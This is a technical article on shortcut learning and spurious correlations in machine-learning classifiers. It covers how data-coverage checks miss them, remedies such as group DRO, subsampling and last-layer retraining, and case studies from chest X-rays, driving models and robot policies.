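Breaking the score down by cell or by class may not reveal the problem. Each of the 18 cells has 1,800 crops where place and label agree and 200 where they disagree, so accuracy within every cell is also 96.1%. The classifier finds 96.1% of all pedestrians and correctly rejects 96.1% of all other objects. The weakness appears only when someone splits the results by class and place together, as in worst-group accuracy, which would be 70%.

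Even if the roads match the data exactly, the vehicle misses three in ten people who cross away from a marked crossing. If the roads differ from the data, the overall figures get worse too. In a rural area where half of the pedestrians are on the open road, the classifier would find 84.5% of all pedestrians (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.70).

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds data set to study this pattern under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

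| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) list the same four counts but swap the two kinds of bird. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who made the data set and identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land.

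All four combinations are present, so coverage is 100% if background is the only attribute and the minimum is 50 images per class. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, normally until it classified every training image correctly. On the test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land, the smallest group, make up only 1.2% of that data, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose just 1.2 points of average accuracy.

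A stricter minimum would not always catch the problem. The land cell, with 56 images, would fail a minimum of 100. But the same experiment gave a worse result on CelebA, whose smallest group is the 1,387 blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" tend to accompany contradictions, the smallest group has 1,521 examples, and the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%. Both data sets would pass with a minimum of 1,000 per class.

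Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, and worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively. If the required minimum count is low enough, the 50% and 95% versions both have full coverage, yet their worst-group accuracy differs by 18 points. The 100% version has no birds on a mismatched background, so a count split by class would fail it, while the looser count that ignores class would pass all three versions.

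The same three models had worst-group accuracy between 93.7% and 94.7% when tested on birds against a plain grey background. They had learned to recognise the birds, but a background associated with the other class often outweighed the bird in their predictions.

### Weighting the worst group

Developers who know that a cue predicts the label can change how they train. The method that Sagawa and colleagues studied is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

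minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summing over the examples i in group g.

Here θ is the model's weights, g is a group defined by a combination of label and cue, and n_g is the number of training examples in that group. The pedestrian data would have four groups: pedestrians at crossings, pedestrians on the open road, and other objects in each place.

The training procedure keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes some examples, increases the weights of groups with high losses, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and then adjusts the model in proportion to them. If the classifier does badly on pedestrians on the open road, that group's influence on training grows until the group's loss comes down.

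With standard settings, the method left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training, but raised it to 76.9% on Waterbirds. The gains were limited because the networks fitted every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and there was no worst group left to improve.

Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy once Sagawa and colleagues prevented the networks from fitting the training data completely. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, its worst-group accuracy reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Ordinary training with the same penalty did worse than before, with 21.3% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds despite an average of 95.7%.

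Models usually generalise less well from small groups, so a further refinement adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant that the developers tune. In the pedestrian data, this term would be three times as large for the groups of 1,800 as for the groups of 16,200. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

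A simpler alternative, upweighting, samples every group equally often during training. In a final comparison with more tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with upweighting and 91.4% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, upweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% versus 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Some groups are harder to learn than others, so sampling them equally doesn't guarantee equal accuracy.

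### Throwing data away

Subsampling cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. In the pedestrian data, keeping 200 crops per class in each of the 18 cells leaves 7,200 of the 36,000 crops. Place then no longer predicts whether a crop shows a pedestrian, because half of the crops in each place do. In Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 224 of 4,795 images.

Subsampling works fairly well even when it discards 80% or 95% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments averaged 73.5% with ordinary training, 78.8% with subsampling and 80.5% with group DRO. Subsampling trained about seven times faster than group DRO.

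Subsampling probably works because making the groups equal in size removes the large majority that makes a cue worth using. For one family of linear classifiers, *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that subsampling can lower worst-group error when the data have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). Upweighting keeps all the data, but in an artificial example from Idrissi and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy fell as training continued, so developers would have to stop training at the right moment.

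Balancing also creates a problem that guidance on data quality does not resolve. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, distinguish correlations that exist in the world from correlations that sampling creates. People tend to cross at marked crossings, so a larger random sample would reproduce the 90-to-10 split, and a balanced sample would misrepresent how often people appear on the open road. A developer who has to show both representativeness and balance must choose between them in this case, or use a separate data set for each. The choice also affects average accuracy, which was 97.0% with ordinary training and 93.5% with group DRO in the final Waterbirds comparison by Sagawa and colleagues.

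### Retraining the last layer

The test on grey backgrounds led Kirichenko and colleagues to a remedy that needs less computation. The early layers of an image network turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer adds these up with different weights to reach a decision. If the features for the bird are already there, only the weights in the last layer need to change. Their method freezes the earlier layers and retrains the last one on a small data set in which the groups are equally common.

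This depends on the network having learned the right features. They tested that with images like those Shah and colleagues used, in which a handwritten digit sits above a second picture. Even where the network got every image in the worst group wrong, a simple classifier trained on its features could often recover the content of the lower half. So a network may compute a feature that its output ignores. The exception was the hardest case, in which the digit always matched the label and the lower half was a photograph of a car or truck. *HSFM* (2026), a newer method that also freezes the feature layers, is based on the same premise that the fault often lies in the decision rule.

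A comparison table in *SAGE* (2026) lists last-layer retraining at 92.9% worst-group accuracy and 93.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds. How strong these figures look depends heavily on which results they are compared with.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Subsampling | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 91.4% | – | – |
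| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 89.1% | – |
| *SAGE* | – | 89.9% | – | 92.9% |

Group DRO improves on ordinary training by almost 28 points in one row and by less than 2 in another. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which developers set aside for such choices. That wider search probably explains much of the difference. A large part of the benefit may therefore come from measuring worst-group accuracy and tuning for it, whatever the training method.

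### The need for group labels

All these methods require someone to know the cue and record it for at least some of the examples. This is easy for the pedestrian classifier because place is a listed attribute, so every crop is already tagged with it. The developers could apply any of the remedies once they had counted how often each place occurs with each label, but developers who see a coverage figure of 100% have no reason to do so.

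Group labels matter most when developers choose between models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, mean worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks fell by 10.4 points for subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO and 15.6 for ordinary training. Waterbirds makes tuning unusually easy because its validation set has each kind of bird equally often on land and water. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training set, which developers would normally have.

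The labels can be imperfect, though, and a developer who only roughly identifies the spurious attribute can still get most of the benefit. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with labels for wearing lipstick and four distracting attributes, such as smiling and eyeglasses. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

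### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

Waterbirds has one planted cue, but real pictures have many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a data set with two planted cues. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has a car in the middle, an urban or country background, and an urban or country object to the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both cues therefore match in 90.25% of images, exactly one doesn't match in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

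According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the training set has 4,000 images of each type of car. It therefore includes all eight combinations of car, background and object, though the two rarest have only ten images each.

Li and colleagues gave each method labels for the background, the object or both. For each group, they report how far accuracy drops from its average on data like the training data. The accuracies below are calculated from those drops.

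| Method and labels used | Unusual background only | Unusual object only | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Subsampling, background labels | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampling, object labels | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
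| Subsampling, both | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Last-layer retraining, background labels | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Last-layer retraining, object labels | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Last-layer retraining, both | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

Whenever a method had labels for one cue, accuracy fell on images where the other cue was unusual. The largest drop came from subsampling with object labels, where accuracy on cars with an unusual background fell from 82.3% to 32.9%. Balancing the objects leaves 800 images, and the background still matches the car in 95% of them.

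Worst-group accuracy would not have shown this damage. It rose from 28.4% to 30.7%, because the worst group was still the one in which both cues were unusual. But that group is 19 times rarer than the group whose accuracy fell by nearly 50 points.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the pattern with a simplified linear model that sums weighted votes from its features. Suppose the car has a weight of 2, the background 3 and the object 2. For an image where only the background is unusual, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the model is right. If the developers remove the object's influence, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the model is wrong. The object was a shortcut, but it had been helping to offset the background, which was another shortcut. When both the background and the object are unusual, removing the object's influence improves the total from 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 to −1, but the answer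 is still wrong.

Alavi proves that, in this model, neutralising another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy but can lower the accuracy of particular groups. The developers need to neutralise only enough cues for the stable feature to outweigh the remaining ones combined.

Group DRO largely solved the problem when it had labels for both cues, but balancing the data by hand discards more of it as the number of cues grows. Subsampling UrbanCars to balance both cues leaves ten images in each of the eight groups, or 80 of the original 8,000, and average accuracy fell to 71.1%.

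Li and colleagues propose a method that needs only the types of shortcut, not a label for each image. It edits the training images to change each cue, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit, and combines these layers. On UrbanCars it reached at least 90% in all three columns, but someone still has to name the cues first. *MiMu* (2025), a later method for handling several shortcuts at once, leaves unknown shortcuts and interactions between shortcuts as open problems.

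### Stronger measures of coverage

A better measure of the data might at least alert developers to a correlation before they train anything. One family of measures comes from software testing, where engineers often test every pair of settings because testing every full combination would take too long. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way combinatorial coverage as

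(number of t-way value combinations that appear in the data) ÷ (number of valid t-way combinations).

For t = 2, the pedestrian data have 9 pairs of light and weather, 6 of light and place, and 6 of weather and place, and all 21 are present. These pairs don't include labels, but *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) treats the class as one more factor. That adds 16 pairs, such as "open road, pedestrian", and all 37 pairs are present. All 36 four-way combinations of light, weather, place and label are also present. The four-way count is the same as class-split coverage with a minimum of one crop.

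Including the label makes the measure more useful. If the developers had no pedestrians on the open road, pairwise coverage would drop to 36 of 37, and they could find the problem from the missing pair. If pedestrians were missing only from the open road at night, every pair would still be present, and the developers would need to check three-way combinations to notice the gap. But one example is enough to cover a combination, so a correlation of 90%, or even 99.9%, leaves the score at 100%.

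A related measure gives the share of combinations in one data set that are missing from another, such as combinations in the test data that never occur in training. For the pedestrian data it would be zero, and would stay zero even if most of the pedestrians in the test set were on the open road. Measures like these are good at finding gaps, and *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a data set with greater coverage produced a better model, but they were not designed to measure proportions.

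Balance within cells does measure proportions. The developers take the share of the smaller class in each cell, which is 10% in all 18, so every cell would fail a requirement of at least 40%. The same requirement would also expose a shortcut that depends on a combination of attributes. Suppose pedestrians were common at crossings by day and on the open road at night, while other objects were common on the open road by day and at crossings at night. Place and light might each predict nothing alone, but together they would predict the label, and the classes would be unequal within the cells.

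Mutual information summarises the link between a cue and the label in one number. It measures how much knowing the cue reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(A; Y) = Σ p(a, y) × log₂[p(a, y) ÷ (p(a) × p(y))],

where the sum runs over every combination of cue value a and label y. With two equally common classes, it is 0 bits if the cue is uninformative and 1 bit if the cue determines the label. For the pedestrian data it is 0.53 bits for place and 0 for both light and weather, which points straight at the problem. After subsampling it is 0 for all three.

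Low mutual information does not prove safety, however. Counts from Idrissi and colleagues give 0.54 bits for background in Waterbirds, or 69% of the uncertainty about the label, but only 0.08 bits, or 14%, for gender in CelebA. Yet Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training did worse on the worst group in CelebA than on the worst group in Waterbirds. Most men and most women in CelebA are not blond, so gender is a poor guide to hair colour overall. Mutual information averages over everyone, and blond men are too rare to affect it much. The balance check would catch them, because only 2% of the men are blond.

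| Measure | Pedestrian data | Shortcut it would expose | Shortcut it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise coverage with label | 37 of 37 | A listed value that never occurs with one class | Place, at 90% |
| Four-way coverage with label | 36 of 36 | A combination of conditions with one class absent | Any correlation with a few exceptions |
| Smaller class's share of each cell | 10% in every cell | Any listed attribute, or combination of them, that predicts the label | A cue that varies within cells |
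| Mutual information with label | 0.53 bits for place | A single attribute that predicts the label across much of the data | Combinations of attributes, and cues that mislead only in a rare group |

Balance within cells and mutual information complement each other, and both take little extra work to compute from the tags that a developer who reports coverage already has.

### Cues that are not on the list

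All of these measures are computed from a table of tags and labels, so two data sets with the same table get the same scores, whatever is in the pictures. If someone stamped a small mark on every pedestrian crop in the balanced set of 7,200, coverage would still be 100%, the classes would still be equal in every cell, and mutual information would still be zero for light, weather and place.

Li and colleagues found a natural case of this in ImageNet, a widely used image collection. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested, including some pretrained on billions of images.

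Even a careful list of operating conditions would probably omit watermarks, because a watermark comes from how someone produced the image and is not a condition in which the system operates. The same is true of the faint traces that a particular camera leaves in an image.

Developers could add suspected cues to the list. Ten more attributes with two values each would turn the 18 cells into 18,432, and at 100 crops per class and cell they would need about 3.7 million crops. Checking each new cue against the label separately takes much less work because it needs only the tags and one small table per cue. But developers can do this only for cues that someone has thought of and recorded. Testing after a repair has the same limit. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids the known shortcuts, and that removing those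 can lead it to rely on others.

A record of every feature would not by itself identify the shortcuts, because a valid feature, such as a person's shape, also has high mutual information with the label "pedestrian". Alavi cites a result that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature is stable. If shape and a camera trace both matched the label in every crop, no calculation on the data could show which would still match it on a new road. People can tell because they know what a pedestrian is and how the pictures were taken.

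## Shortcuts found in medical, driving and robot models

Researchers have found shortcuts in models that read X-rays, drive cars and control robot arms. How much a finding weakens a coverage claim depends on what the training data contained. If a model fails in a condition that its training data included, coverage did not prevent the failure. If the condition was missing, a more careful coverage check might have revealed the gap, so the finding is a reason to improve such checks.

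### Traces of the hospital and the scanner

Chest X-rays differ between hospitals in ways unrelated to the patient, such as the make of scanner, the image processing, and the small metal markers technicians use to show left and right. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied how these differences affect pneumonia detection, using 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained models on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept the Indiana images for testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

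The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows how a model did after training on both NIH and Mount Sinai images. The last column is the share of images without pneumonia that the model correctly ruled out when the threshold was low enough to catch at least 95% of cases.

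| Test images | AUC | Correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | 70.6% |
| NIH only | 0.733 | 23.4% |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 | 45.1% |
| Indiana | 0.815 | 23.0% |

Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model scored higher on images from two hospitals combined than on images from either one alone. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH, so a model can classify most of the combined images correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network trained to recognise the hospital identified it correctly in more than 99.9% of images from the two.

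Both hospitals supplied images with and without pneumonia, including 1,353 NIH images with it, so a coverage check that listed the hospital as an attribute would have passed. Within each hospital, the model ranked images about as well as a model trained only on that hospital's images. But a screening programme also needs a threshold, and the 70.6% comes from using the same one for both hospitals. The published figures imply that this threshold ruled out at least three quarters of the NIH images without pneumonia, far more than the 23.4% that the model could rule out there while catching 95% of cases. If the NIH scores follow roughly bell-shaped curves, the model would have missed about half of the pneumonia cases at NIH while still catching 95% across the two hospitals. This is an estimate because Zech and colleagues don't report the misses by hospital at a shared threshold.

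They also tested the effect of the correlation directly. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
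| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the models did on the same-distribution test and the worse they did in Indiana. Indiana's absence from the training data was not enough to cause this drop, because the model from the balanced group did about as well there as at the hospitals it was trained on. However, only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are imprecise.

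Data from a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

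Part of the difference between the hospitals may come from the labels. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present if a radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two. Labelling rules that differ between sites can therefore help create a correlation between site and label, even if each site applies its rule consistently.

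### COVID-19

Early models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had a more extreme version of the same problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of data set that several published models had used. Its 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, and its 112,120 negative images all came from NIH. Models lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

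This failure is weaker evidence against coverage claims. The Spanish hospitals were missing from the training data, and neither source had both positive and negative images. Counting images by source and class would have revealed two empty cells. In a second data set, the positive and negative images came from different collections in the same Spanish region. But models trained on it also did well on new images from those collections and badly on images from elsewhere. Simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

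DeGrave and colleagues then ran an intervention test, changing one cue and leaving the rest of the image alone. They swapped the markers that show left and right between one positive and one negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more. The test shows that markers can have a very large effect on the model's output, but one pair of images cannot show how often they determine it.

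Later work suggests that such cues are hard to remove by cleaning up the images. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes models that had to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. The researchers had removed large age differences between the groups, avoided artefacts from low-resolution figures, and cropped the images to the lungs, but the models could still use traces of the data source.

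More careful data collection seems to reduce shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compares four collections. In COVIDx, an early collection by computer scientists, positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. The other three, curated by medical professionals, showed no such differences, though they could still contain cues that nobody tested for.

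### Traces of the camera

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, the networks that turn pictures into features for other models. Cameras and image-processing software also leave faint, rarely noticed patterns in the pixels of ordinary photographs, and some kinds of picture tend to come from particular equipment or settings. For example, in LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

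To control the strength of such a link, they recompressed every training image in ImageNet with one of 22 JPEG settings. They assigned one setting to each class and varied the share of images that followed the assignment, giving the rest a random setting. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version and tested it on the original test images and on copies compressed according to the same scheme as the training data.

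As the link grew stronger, accuracy rose on the copies and fell on the original images, although weak links made no noticeable difference on the originals. A developer who tested only on data from the same distribution would have concluded that the model was improving.

When 80% of the images followed the assignment, every class still had images under all 22 settings, though only about a dozen under each setting not assigned to it. Coverage would therefore be complete, but with a low minimum number of images per combination of class and setting. However, the original test images had not been recompressed, so the loss of accuracy is not a clear example of a model failing under a condition that its training data covered.

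The researchers also added a single layer to existing encoders and trained it to hide the JPEG setting. This made the encoders less sensitive to that setting and to other traces, including the type of camera. In the UrbanCars experiments, by contrast, removing one cue increased reliance on another. Sensitivity to camera and compression traces may fall together because both are fine-grained patterns in the pixels, whereas a background and a fire hydrant have little in common. Stojnić and colleagues do not establish how much these traces affect the tasks people use encoders for.

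### Treatment mistaken for disease

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, and a patient who has one has already been diagnosed. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images to recognise 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set.

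| Pneumothorax images | AUC | Positive predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The model's overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published result for the same design. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so this score mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated. The model was much worse at finding untreated pneumothoraces, which can be life-threatening.

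The chest drain result is among the most direct evidence against inferring safety from coverage. The model did badly on cases without a drain, even though its training set almost certainly contained many of them. Nobody labelled the drains in the training set, but its images came from the same collection as the test images. A list of operating conditions would be unlikely to include "chest drain", because the term describes the patient's treatment.

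The lower score does not prove that the model used the drain as a cue. Cases without a drain may be harder, for example because the collapse is smaller, and their labels may be less reliable. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models on two data sets were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, for both sexes and whether or not the label recorded a pneumothorax. Case difficulty is unlikely to explain the higher confidence on images without a recorded pneumothorax. Wrong labels could explain some of it, since a patient with a drain may still have a pneumothorax that the label omits.

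Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for the wider problem of a model doing much worse on some unlabelled subgroups of a class, whether or not a shortcut is the cause. In a test set with 643 hip fractures, another network found 98.1% of the fractures overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a third network had an AUC of 0.98 for images that showed metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Of the images in which a radiologist saw degenerative disease, 40% lacked the "abnormal" label. Bad labels and poor performance can be concentrated in the same subgroup, and an average error rate would hide both.

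*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes splitting test results by recorded attributes as the standard approach in medicine, but notes that this cannot find failures that depend on unrecorded properties of the image signal. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem at the level of whole diagnoses in models that process both images and text. The labels in the NIH collection came from written reports and had known errors, so the paper repeats its main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

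### The vehicle's own motion

In imitation learning, a driving model learns by copying recorded human driving. The recordings contain cues that result from the driver's actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives a standard example, a dashboard brake light that is visible to the model. When the driver brakes for a hazard, the light turns on and usually stays on while the braking continues. A model can therefore learn to brake whenever the light is on and give little weight to the hazard.

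Past speed can also be a shortcut. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds while a system records ten frames per second. The rule "do what the car did in the last frame" is right in 299 of the 300 frames and wrong only when the driver pulls away. In a recording, the rule is right again one frame later, because the human driver has already started the car moving. If a model following this rule controlled the car, the car would stay at the light.

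*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) reports driving results that fit this explanation. Some models received only an overhead view of the scene, and others also received the car's past path. The second group did better on held-out recordings but drove worse. In the paper's own experiments on other tasks, extra information also led to worse behaviour.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) tested models in a driving simulator and found an "inertia problem", in which the car stops and never moves again. Recordings of human drivers include plenty of ordinary stops and starts, but few examples of a car that has stopped for no reason, because competent drivers rarely do that. In one sense, then, the condition was missing from the data. But a list of light, weather and road types would not reveal this gap, because the gap depends on the mistakes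 the model makes.

A related problem affects open-loop tests. These tests compare a model's planned path with a human driver's recorded path, and the plan never moves the car. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a small network that received the car's past path, speed and similar readings but no camera or laser data. On the nuScenes driving data, it planned about as well as models that used such data, and its average distance from the human path was about 20% lower.

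*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) then examined models that receive both camera images and "ego status" (the car's speed, acceleration and turning angle). Once ego status was available, it largely determined the planned path, and the models made less use of the sensor data. The two results show that a planner could pass this test in every recorded condition without detecting anything on the road.

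Researchers disagree about how much this discredits open-loop tests. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that the tests are still useful because they are fast, and that their value depends on the choice of test data and metrics. Its model outperformed earlier ones with and without ego status, on straight roads and in turns, and in both open-loop tests and tests where the model controls the car. Consistent gains across these comparisons are much better evidence than a single nuScenes score.

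### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. If each task in the training data has its own scene, a model can work out the task from the scene and ignore the instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on pairs of tasks in which a visual cue always matched the instruction. In one simulation, the robot put a block on the left mat against a brown background and on the right mat against a white one. The researchers then swapped the cues, so that the instruction matched one task and the scene matched the other.

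The table gives baseline results for some of the models. SmolVLA is a small robot model, SmolVLA-V1 is a variant built on an older vision-language model, and π₀ is much larger. "Followed the cue" means the robot attempted the task that matched the scene.

| Cue | Model | Success with matching cue | Success with swapped cue | Followed the swapped cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle (simulation) | π₀ | 70% | 0% | 99% |
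| Camera angle (simulation) | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Background (simulation) | π₀ | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Background (simulation) | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Cup colour (real robot) | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour (real robot) | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour and background (real robot) | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Cup colour and background (real robot) | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |

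On the real robot, SmolVLA-V1's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when the cup and background no longer matched the instruction. Each real-robot result comes from a single trained model and 40 trials, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The training data contained every task and every cue but only two of the four combinations. It would have passed a coverage check that counted tasks and cues separately but failed one that counted their combinations. The version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird would also fail a check of combinations. These experiments are therefore evidence for checking combinations and against coverage claims that rely on separate counts.

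Training data alone do not determine whether a model follows the cue. In the simulations, SmolVLA never followed it, although π₀ almost always did after training on the same demonstrations. SmolVLA still usually failed when the cue was swapped, so a low rate of following the cue does not make a model reliable.

Gerigk and colleagues reduced the problem with task scrubbing. They trained an extra classifier to identify the task from the image features, and trained the visual part of the model to make this difficult, so that the instruction became the easier guide to the task. In the camera-angle test, π₀'s success with swapped cues rose from 0% to 48%, and the model stopped following the cue. Results for a newer model, π₀.₅, were less consistent. In one of three training runs it still followed the cue about 90% of the time, and average success with matching cues fell from 66% to 45%.

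Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, trained four robot models on eight simulated tasks, with 500 demonstrations per task, and then tested them with three to five unrelated objects on the table. With these objects, the success rate of π₀.₅, one of the four models, fell from 94% to 61% at stacking blocks and from 90% to 58% at a coffee-making task. When they trained the model to direct its attention to the relevant objects and the robot, its success rates with the same objects present rose to 88% and 85%.

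The distracting objects were missing from the demonstrations, so a coverage check that listed clutter as an attribute could have found this gap. It is also less clear that a shortcut caused the drop, since the models may just have struggled with an unfamiliar scene. Sun and colleagues support their explanation with maps of the models' attention, which overlapped poorly with the relevant objects before the extra training. But Gerigk and colleagues found that attention can be a misleading guide to what a model relies on. When they penalised attention to the image, π₀ still followed the swapped cue 68% of the time.

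### When more data help

More data of the same kind may not weaken a shortcut, and sometimes strengthens it. In the driving simulator, the inertia problem became more common as training data increased for models without ImageNet pretraining. Overall driving by these models improved only slightly, and in one setting, dense traffic in a new town with new weather, it got worse when the data grew from 50 to 100 hours.

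Larger image collections do not guarantee that a model avoids shortcuts either. Stojnić and colleagues found that encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to compression and camera traces than encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which has far fewer images and classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between class and JPEG settings was 0.067 in the larger collection and 0.047 in the smaller one. Both values are low, and the training methods differed slightly, so this comparison alone would not prove much.

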